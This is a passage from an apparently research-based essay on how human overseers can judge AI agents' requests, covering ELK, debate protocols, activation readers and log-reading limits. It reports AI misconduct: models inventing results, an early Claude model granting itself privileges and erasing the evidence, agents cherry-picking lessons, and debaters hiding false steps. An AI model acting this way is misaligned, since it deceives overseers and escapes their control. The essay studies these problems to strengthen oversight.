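The other explanation is length, which none of the three gaps covers. A person who read one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to finish 17 million lines. But much of this length was unnecessary. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) reports that two days after the release, a volunteer proposed removing 28,169 "thin wrappers", steps that do little more than pass on another result. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version they had rewritten with Claude. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, which would take the same reader ten weeks, and the compact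 edition has about 76,000.

A mathematician could confirm every step of the proof without understanding why it works, as with the flow pattern at the waterworks. McBurnett reports Alpöge's view that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign of a badly chosen setup. Later work should help show whether the main obstacle is a missing concept or the proof's length. If someone finds a new definition that reduces the first step to twenty pages that specialists can follow, the obstacle was largely a missing concept, but it was mostly length if removing redundant steps is enough to make the proof clear.

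On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. For now, the readable written guides all leave gaps that the Lean code had closed. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working guide written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, reduces the first step to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. McBurnett also lists a 45-page outline by Rubinstein of the shortened proof, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps it assumes without proof. Leaving gaps for the sake of readability is reasonable if the guide marks them, because readers can turn to the Lean code for the missing steps.

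### Is it enough to know that the proof is correct?

Someone who reads the statement and runs a checker has excellent grounds for believing the hypothesis, without having to trust Alpöge or Claude. But they can't judge the reasons in the proof, or say which of its ideas matters most. Closing the evidential and premise gaps has so far let mathematicians know that the conclusion is right, but not judge the argument for it.

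In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede consider this a serious failing. They say proofs have traditionally been intelligible, and mathematicians could share the ideas in them. A proof also lets a reader believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because the reader can in principle check the proof alone. A computer can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of such proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

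Mathematicians already rely on a great deal they haven't checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and presents Lean as a way to relieve it. Checking without understanding also predates AI. Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to slides published by Lean (2026), the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

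Writing for human readers doesn't guarantee correctness either. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician announced a rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, which used no AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Like the Tortoise's extra premise, that step assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

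Checking a proof, then, seems to be enough for relying on its result. Hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those consequences now hold regardless of how Alpöge proved it. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case when people want to do something new with the ideas, but even then understanding may not have to come first. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of related functions, although the extension still depends on three published theorems.

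The same distinction applies to an overseer. If the water operator could check that closing the intake tonight was right, that would be enough for tonight, but it wouldn't help them tell when the same advice would be wrong.

### From finding a proof to absorbing it

Three months before Alpöge's release, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He divides work on a problem into five stages, and finding a proof is only the first.

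| Stage | What it involves | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Finding a proof | Released on 20 November |
| Verification | Confirming that it is correct | Certified on 21 November |
| Exposition | Explaining it clearly | Several partial drafts |
| Digestion | Other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work | Just beginning |
| Canonicalization | The result enters textbooks, with the right proof instead of the first one | Still to come |

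Tao points out that formal verification makes correctness independent of the author's reputation or diligence. He expects AI to keep speeding up the first two stages, so that proofs accumulate faster than people can absorb them. Digestion depends on the community; authors and their tools can only encourage it.

AI explains mathematics with mixed results. Tao finds that it often dwells on trivial steps and rushes through the most interesting ones. The English version of the Riemann proof that Claude produced for Alpöge exceeded 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½.

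Tao also thinks an explanation can be too polished. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers learn where to slow down. If an AI makes every step read equally smoothly, readers lose this signal. Similarly, an operator reading a well-written deference query might have no way to tell which sentence the agent was least sure of.

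### Proving Euclid again

The models may also construct arguments differently from people. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could use only Euclid's definitions, axioms and earlier propositions, and the model had to list everything it used. The researchers compared these lists with the citations in a standard English edition.

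Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of items both cite by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites four items and another cites five, with three in common, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Proofs from three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 with one another and 0.37 with the human proofs. About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Li and colleagues call the AI's style "building from the ground up".

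About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same path as the human proof in more or less detail, and 27% took a different route. The share taking a different route rose with the difficulty of the proposition, from 10% where the human proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Three runs of one model would be expected to resemble each other more than they resemble one human text, and it included no second human author to show how much people differ. The models also varied, with GPT-6 Astra taking a different route in about 35% of its proofs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7%. The models had to list everything they used, while Euclid leaves many definitions uncited, so some of the difference may come from the models being more explicit rather than reasoning differently.

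That last point matters for overseers because filling in premises can make an argument harder to follow. A reader who knows Pythagoras's theorem needs only its name, and may lose track of the argument if the proof derives the theorem from axioms. Li and colleagues didn't test whether people found the AI proofs harder to understand. But if the Riemann proof is written in the same style, that could partly explain its length.

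### Why few decisions allow this kind of checking

Mathematicians could certify the proof without understanding it because they had agreed on the exact statement and the axioms, and because every step was deductive. The requests an overseer receives rarely meet these conditions.

Suppose the reservoir holds 12 million litres and the town uses at most one million litres an hour. A computer can prove that at least 10 million litres will remain after a two-hour closure. It can't prove that tonight's demand will stay below that limit, that the gauge is accurate or that the backup main is down, so the operator needs evidence for each. The operator also has to judge how much weak pressure in the upper town is worth accepting to save a pump, which no proof can settle.

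Software comes closer to mathematics, but even there proofs usually cover only a small part of what matters. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. Its developer proved a few properties, but most of the work was ordinary engineering, and two test suites define what the site has to do. To prove that an update to such a site was safe, someone would first have to define "safe" precisely. Precise statements can be long even in mathematics. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides.

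Narrower claims are more promising. A coding agent that has rewritten a slow function could attach a machine-checked proof that the new version always returns the same results as the old one. The overseer could then approve the change without following the new code, provided they read carefully what the proof claims to show. If the claim covered only positive inputs, for example, the proof could be valid and the new version could still break the program.

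## How the gaps interact, and how to find out which one is at work

The operator at the waterworks had only one gap on each of the three nights. An overseer may well have several at once, and one gap can stop the remedy for another from working.

### Silence about something unfamiliar

A party that can prove what it knows will usually reveal nearly all of it, because the listener treats silence as bad news. This requires the listener to know what kind of information the party could be withholding. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2011) describes a case where the listener does not know this.

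A seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it with certificates. The better the product, the more of it the buyer wants, and the seller always wants to sell more. The product is either low or high grade. It may also have a second feature, which makes a high-grade product better and a low-grade one worse. Suppose the buyer would order these quantities:

| Product | Buyer who knows the feature exists | Buyer who has never heard of it |
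|---|---|---|
| Low grade, with the feature | 10 | 20 |
| Low grade, without it | 20 | 20 |
| High grade, without it | 30 | 30 |
| High grade, with it | 40 | 40 |

The usual result holds if the buyer knows that the feature exists. A buyer who has never heard of it judges every product as if the feature were absent. The seller of a high-grade product with the feature shows a certificate for the feature, which tells the buyer that it exists. The seller of a low-grade product with the feature proves only the grade and sells 20 instead of 10. The unaware buyer therefore makes a mistake only when the feature is bad news.

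*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) reaches the same result for a seller with a quality rating, assuming that a buyer who has never heard of ratings doesn't change their beliefs when they see none. Real buyers may be more suspicious, but general suspicion would lower their opinion of honest sellers too.

Suppose potassium in the river makes the waterworks' ammonia probe read too high, and the probe signs its readings of both so that the operator can verify them. An agent that always wants the intake closed shows the operator a genuine ammonia reading of 4 and doesn't mention potassium. An operator who knew about the interference would ask for the potassium reading and take a refusal as a bad sign. One who didn't know would accept the 4 and be misled, even though the reading is verifiable.

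Here a premise gap is defeating the remedy for an evidential gap, and one sentence about potassium would fix this. A conceptual gap can defeat the same remedy and takes longer to close. If the agent had signed records showing that the unnamed flow pattern was absent, the operator could infer nothing from the agent's silence about them until the operator had learned to recognise the pattern.

An independent log of the files the agent opened helps less than it seemed to earlier, because an entry for potassium readings means little to an overseer who doesn't know why potassium matters. The overseer needs that explanation before seeing the log, and it should come from somebody other than the agent. In an example from *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a contractor earns more by keeping the client unaware that a contractor's costs could be lower still. But a single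 lesson during training would be enough for the overseer to draw conclusions from the agent's silence about potassium on every later night.

### The diamond in the vault

The operator might instead ask the agent, "Is there anything about this reading that would change my mind?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines whether an AI system can be trained to answer such questions honestly.

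Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out whichever actions lead to a video they like. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture, and people would rate the predicted video highly.

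To predict the false picture, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera would be tampered with. People would easily understand this if told, so the gap is evidential. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a *reporter*, another part of the AI that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A *direct translator* answers based on what the predictor has inferred. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

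| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it after taping a photograph over the lens, and people notice | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the tampering is undetectable | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which can't be in the training data because people would label it wrongly. And if people mislabel 30 of 1,000 training cases in a predictable way, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those 30 wrong labels and the direct translator doesn't.

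More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. A human simulator would be useless at the waterworks on the night of the ammonia. If asked whether the river is safe, it would answer as the operator would from the control-room screens, which show nothing unusual.

The direct translator also has to translate the predictor's concepts into ours. In a simple case, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator then only has to look up the diamond's position. But nobody knows how to find the right translation when the AI's concepts are unfamiliar, and Christiano and colleagues regard this as a crucial part of the problem. So an overseer could face an evidential gap that nobody can close without first dealing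 with a conceptual one.

### A proof that feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into a theorem. Let *Y* be the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is there. An honest agent and one that simulates its evaluator give these answers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Honest:}\quad & \arg\max_{y}\ P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y \mid \text{what the agent observes})\\
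\text{Simulator:}\quad & \arg\max_{y}\ P(Y=y \mid \text{what the evaluator observes})
\end{aligned}
$$

Each picks the most probable value of *Y*, but from different evidence. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible in all conditions is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* produce a simulator. This second result holds for any training method that doesn't prefer one fully capable agent to another, so in that case feedback that depends only on what the agent does can't guarantee that training will avoid a simulator.

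The proof assumes that the agent and the evaluator share all their concepts and that the evaluator reasons correctly about the world, so the problem arises even when the evaluator lacks only evidence. But the theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator. It doesn't establish how often this would happen in real training, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the agent.

### Attempts to read the model directly

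In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center, then ran a competition that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The center's *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which compares two worlds with identical camera views, one where a diamond is safe and one where a hacked camera hides its theft. A reporter that simulates a human must give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But the answers could also differ for some irrelevant reason.

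Another approach, proposed in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it each time how good the evaluator is, and afterwards ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. This might work, but it depends on how the model extrapolates beyond the best evaluator it was trained under, and by the theorem, feedback can't guarantee that.

Most recent work tries to read the model's activations instead. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and found that such directions carry over reasonably well to new kinds of statement. Karvonen and Chua (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. This *activation oracle* could name a secret word that the other model had been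 trained to hint at without saying.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain activations without labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

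These readers can fail in ways similar to the human simulator. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can score well by reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from that, without learning anything about how the model interpreted it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description contained enough information, so the description may also contain false claims. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts, including the ones it was meant to detect.

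Activation readers do reveal some hidden knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. So it had picked up information it couldn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, which suggests that some of this knowledge is hidden only in weaker models.

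The descriptions often contained false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, but when they did this for long, the descriptions became vague. As of late 2026, then, reading activations is a useful source of leads. An operator could reasonably check the potassium reading because a description mentioned it, but shouldn't close the intake on the description alone.

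### Every premise stated and one of them false

An agent might state all its premises in terms the overseer understands, give access to all its evidence, and still leave the overseer unable to judge its argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported running into this problem while testing debate with human judges and debaters. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, their term for an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find.

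Their simplest example is about prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding the factors is so slow that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. A dishonest debater argues that the number is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which, and if the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range into smaller ones.

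Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might learn to distrust that particular trick, but they believe a dishonest debater could do the same for every physics question they studied. The debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater assumes it, then adds another. After ten independent claims of this kind, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is false, and the debater can use the false claim to support the wrong answer without knowing which one it is.

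Checking a few steps of a long argument helps little. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 at random gives only a 2% chance of finding it, and 20 steps from an honest argument of the same length would look much the same. Honest arguments can't always be short, either. Barnes and Christiano drew up two that had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

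This problem is connected to the conceptual gap. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts often have a short argument that depends on concepts a layperson lacks. To avoid those concepts, the expert has to write a much longer argument that may look nothing like their own reasoning, and even the expert may be unable to find a mistake in it. The operator's flow pattern, written out as several thousand conditions on meter readings, would be such an argument. Translating the pattern into familiar terms avoids the conceptual gap but gives a dishonest agent many places to hide an error.

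### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that an honest debater doesn't have to find the mistake. A *prover* makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones. An *estimator* estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims for the next round and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right. This continues until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. In each round, the prover gains by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probabilities will turn out to be too high or too low.

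Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the old rules, the estimator's side had to pick the false one. It had a 10% chance of doing so, and would pick correctly in three such rounds only once in 1,000 debates. Under the new rules, the estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and says that they aren't all true. The prover must show that one of these figures is badly wrong. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the 90% is off by only ten points and the prover gains little.

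But a dishonest *estimator* could give the same figures when all ten claims are true. Each would again be off by only ten points, although the conclusion the estimator draws from them would be completely wrong. The protocol can't tell these two situations apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only if the argument is *stable*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

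$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for a fairly small number ρ. In the example, each claim has a 10% chance of being the false one and the conclusion then fails for certain, so ρ is 10. In a chain of 1,000 necessary steps, it would be 1,000.

Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence are more stable. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Two of the eight would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority. If two chosen at random were wrong, each of the eight would have a one-in-four chance of being among them, so ρ is 4. With 1,200 studies in the same proportion, ρ would still be 4.

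Without stability, an honest estimator can still win on average against a prover who is wrong, without using much more computation than the prover. So the protocol is meant to fail safely, by rejecting some good arguments. The guarantee also requires that the honest prover know the right answer to every smaller claim, and that the person who judges the last round be right. It concerns average payoffs during training, and doesn't ensure that the judge will be right about any particular question.

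The difference in payoff may also be small. With ρ at 4 and three rounds below the first, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256 of the largest single reward. The bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. The result is theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

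They suggest using Lean for mathematical steps, since a proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, and debate for the rest. An operator can apply the same idea without any protocol. If an agent offers a chain of 40 necessary steps and the operator is independently 98% sure of each, the chain has only a 45% chance of holding. A count of what happened on 100 similar nights would be easier to rely on, because a few wrong entries wouldn't change the answer.

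### What happens when the remedy doesn't fit

Each gap has its own remedy, and applying the wrong one can leave the overseer worse off than before. The table uses the three nights at the waterworks.

| Gap | Teach a concept | Show evidence | State a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual (the unnamed pattern) | **The operator learns to recognise the pattern and can check how often a burst followed.** | The operator gets more readings of a kind they already have, and sees nothing unusual in them. | "Pattern 17 is present" gives the operator a name they can't use. |
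| Evidential (ammonia) | A lesson on ammonia repeats what the operator knows, and doesn't show that the level has risen. | **The operator sees a genuine reading or tests the water.** | The operator hears the same claim again and must still take it on trust. |
| Premise (the hot bearing) | A lesson on how bearings fail makes the danger clearer, but the operator still expects the backup main to cover it. | More temperature readings confirm what nobody doubted. | **The operator learns that the backup main is down and can confirm it.** |

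An agent's most likely mistake is probably to send more data, because attaching a log takes almost no effort. With the unnamed pattern, this could do harm, because forty normal-looking readings seem to show that nothing is wrong, and the operator may then refuse more confidently than before.

Other mismatches make the operator more likely to approve. A lesson on ammonia poisoning could frighten the operator into closing the intake even if the probe is faulty. A detailed account of how bearings seize could have a similar effect, and the operator would then make the right decision for the wrong reason. The next time a bearing ran hot, the operator would close the intake even if the backup main was working. An agent that judged its explanations by how often people approved would count all of these as successes.

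### Testing for each gap

A developer or supervisor could look for a conceptual gap by asking the overseer to predict the agent's verdict on new cases. The operator might see the complete readings from 20 past nights, with every relevant premise stated, and say for each night whether the agent would ask to close the intake. If the agent would have asked on half of them, someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. An operator who does no better than chance despite having the evidence and premises probably lacks a concept.

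As with the grandmasters' chess puzzles, an operator who does well may only have learned to copy the agent, including its mistakes. The 20 nights should therefore include some when the agent was wrong, and the supervisor should also score the operator against what actually happened.

The supervisor can test for an evidential gap by giving the overseer the raw data and seeing whether the verdict changes. In the debate experiments, for instance, people who could read the story were right far more often than people who couldn't. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because the data may have confirmed what the overseer already thought, or the overseer may be unable to understand it.

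Friedl and colleagues give examples of both kinds of obstacle. Astronomers had worked out that Neptune must exist and needed only a telescope to observe it, but none knowingly did so until Johann Galle in 1846. By contrast, a person who receives the feed from a drone's laser scanner gets the same cloud of points as the drone's AI but may be unable to tell what objects it shows, in which case access to the feed doesn't help. To find out which obstacle is present, a supervisor could give the overseer two sets of data that ought to lead to opposite decisions. An overseer who can't tell them apart needs teaching first.

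The quickest test for a premise gap is for the supervisor to list the assumptions and ask the overseer which are news to them and whether any would change their decision. The second question is needed because many surprising facts have no bearing on the decision. On the night of the hot bearing, "the backup main is down until Friday" would stand out immediately. The overseer's reply can also point to the other gaps, since "How do you know?" suggests that they need evidence and "What does that mean?" suggests that they need a concept.

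In a live situation, it makes sense to start with the list, which takes a minute, and then try the data. The prediction test takes hours and belongs in training. An overseer who lacks two things may not change their verdict after getting only one of them. A developer with many users could therefore test every combination of the three remedies, including none, in eight groups to see which combinations lead to correct decisions.

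For now, rerunning the agent with one fact changed is a more dependable way to find out which fact drove its decision than using a tool that describes the model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing tested such a tool on questions where a misleading mark pointed to a wrong answer. A judge had to say, from the description of the activations, whether the mark had caused the mistake. Longer training and their improvements to the method made little difference to the results. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools of this kind were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

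### When the agent's own account is wrong

All three remedies normally depend on the agent, which chooses the examples that teach a concept, supplies the evidence and states the premises. An agent that misreports can therefore defeat all three.

Suppose the old records contain 200 nights with the flow pattern, and that a main burst on 40 of them. The agent picks 30 nights for the lesson, including 25 with a burst. Nothing in the lesson is false, and the operator learns to recognise a real pattern, but comes away thinking the pattern leads to a burst 83% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The operator could avoid this by having someone else draw the 30 nights at random.

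Invented evidence is a more straightforward case, and models do produce it. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool it needed was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Descriptions of its activations sometimes revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records". Bazzani and Mossing also recount an audit of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had given itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of that model's activations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

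Such a tool doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to write, but it can also produce unfounded claims. The operator still needs to check its warnings against something else, such as a bottle of river water or the maintenance board.

The tests for gaps need the same protection. If the agent picks the 20 nights, it can pick ones it got right, and if it writes the list of assumptions, it can leave out the one that matters. Someone other than the agent should choose the nights, take the raw data straight from the instruments, and ask a colleague who knows the plant to add to the list.

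## How each gap changes as agents become more capable

A more capable agent at the waterworks might read ten times as many instruments, which would tend to widen the evidential gap. It might also find more patterns that nobody has named, which would widen the conceptual gap, and write clearer requests, which would narrow the premise gap. There is some evidence on each of these effects, though much of it is indirect.

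### A longer log and the same hour

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Public models reached up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months, while people's reading speed stays the same.

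Suppose an agent's log grows by 20,000 words for every hour that the task would take a skilled person. The log includes the files the agent opened, the output of its commands and its reasoning. The 20,000-word figure is an assumption, and real logs vary widely. An overseer who reads 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, can read 14,400 words in an hour.

| Length of the task | Words in the log | Share the overseer reads in an hour |
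|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20,000 | 72% |
| 8 hours | 160,000 | 9% |
| 27 hours | 540,000 | 2.7% |
| 270 hours | 5.4 million | 0.27% |

Reading the whole log of the 27-hour task would take 37.5 hours, which is longer than a skilled person would need to do the task. The last row is a projection that assumes task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold in a year. That trend may not continue, and better agents may need fewer steps for the same task.

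The 27 hours is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62, and the overseer's hour would cover between 6% and 1% of the log.

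Reading pages at random wouldn't help much. If only one page of the 27-hour log reveals a mistake, an overseer who reads for an hour has a 2.7% chance of reading that page. If any one of 20 scattered pages would reveal it, the chance of reading at least one of them is about 42%.

### Summaries and testimony

The agent could attach a 1,000-word summary, which takes about four minutes to read. But an overseer who reads only the summary has to trust the agent's account of what is in the log, so the evidential gap remains.

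References to the log would help. If the summary makes 40 claims and each links to a 200-word passage, the overseer can read the summary and every passage in under 40 minutes. The reading takes no longer for a log of five million words than for one of 500,000, as long as the decision still rests on about 40 claims. The passages must come from a record that the agent can't edit.

Some important claims, such as "I changed no customer records", can't be supported by a link to a passage. To check that one, the overseer would need a separate program that searches the database's own list of changes. Such programs can check a great deal when the question is precise. For the Riemann proof, they checked 17 million lines that nobody had read. For a vaguer claim, such as "I found no sign of a security problem", there may be no program to run.

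The agent may also leave out passages that count against its proposal, so a second agent would have to search the same log for them. People would then check the few passages the agents found.

All this depends on how well agents choose which claims to show the overseer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is the same as summarising a log, but both require judgement about what matters. If this judgement improves more slowly than the ability to finish long tasks, logs will grow faster than agents' ability to pick out the 40 claims an overseer needs. The evidential gap will therefore probably widen more for overseers who rely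 on reading than for those who can get answers to precise questions from instruments and programs that the agent doesn't control.

### Do capable models come to share concepts?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, that neural networks converge on the same internal representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. If people's concepts reflect that same world, the conceptual gap might shrink by itself.

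Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing which items two models represent as similar. Suppose a vision model processes 1,001 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision model. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many of the ten match. Two unrelated networks would have 1% of these matches on average. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as models became more capable.

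*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger networks can look more alike than they are. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once give even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of activations in each layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to match by chance.

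To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their photographs, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled items produced. After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Items still had the same neighbours across networks, but the distances between them differed.

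Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a best match can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still showed more overall similarity, so they consider the question open. They also examined *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reports convergence in the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. About 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree result mostly repeats the finding about neighbours.

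Some of the similarity does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

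Even if all models converged on the same concepts, the conceptual gap would not close, because people might lack some of those concepts. A second agent might then recognise the unnamed flow pattern immediately but be no better than the first at explaining it to the operator.

### Comparing models with people

Vision research allows a more direct comparison with people. In studies from 2022 and 2023, Fel, Linsley and their colleagues found that the most accurate vision models had become less like human or monkey vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) brings together and extends this work.

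In one experiment, researchers recorded neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects. They fitted a formula that predicts the neurons' responses to a picture from an artificial neural network's activations, then tried it on new pictures. Predictions improved as networks became better at naming objects, up to about 70% accuracy on a standard test called ImageNet. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks made worse predictions. EVA-02, a 2023 network that names objects more accurately than people do, matched the neurons no better than a network from 2019.

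In another test, volunteers marked the parts of a picture that they considered most useful for recognising the object. Researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that best matched people's marks captured about half the variation in them. More accurate networks matched them much less closely, partly because they relied on backgrounds, textures and labels in the picture.

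A larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), compared over 600 vision models with eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. The match improved with more training data and computation, then levelled off rather than declining, whatever the recording method. The two results are compatible because Gokce and colleagues tracked the amount of training, whereas Linsley and colleagues tracked accuracy and looked at the best match at each level of accuracy. In both studies, the match eventually stopped improving as networks became bigger and better at their task.

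Whether concepts diverge depends partly on what developers train for. Linsley and colleagues describe networks whose vision became more humanlike after training on the volunteers' marks. Gokce and colleagues trained networks on brain recordings and found that the match kept improving as they added data, with one noisy set of recordings as the main exception.

These scores are hard to interpret, though. The largest improvement that Gokce and colleagues found came from using more recordings to fit the formula that translates activations into brain responses, which raises the score without changing the network. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) similarly warns that a network may predict brain responses well without working as a brain does.

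Tests of language models give mixed results. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) asked 77 open models questions such as "Is a lion more like a banjo or a car?" and compared their answers with a map of concepts built from 4.7 million human judgements. Models trained to follow instructions came closer to the human map, but the number of parameters made little difference.

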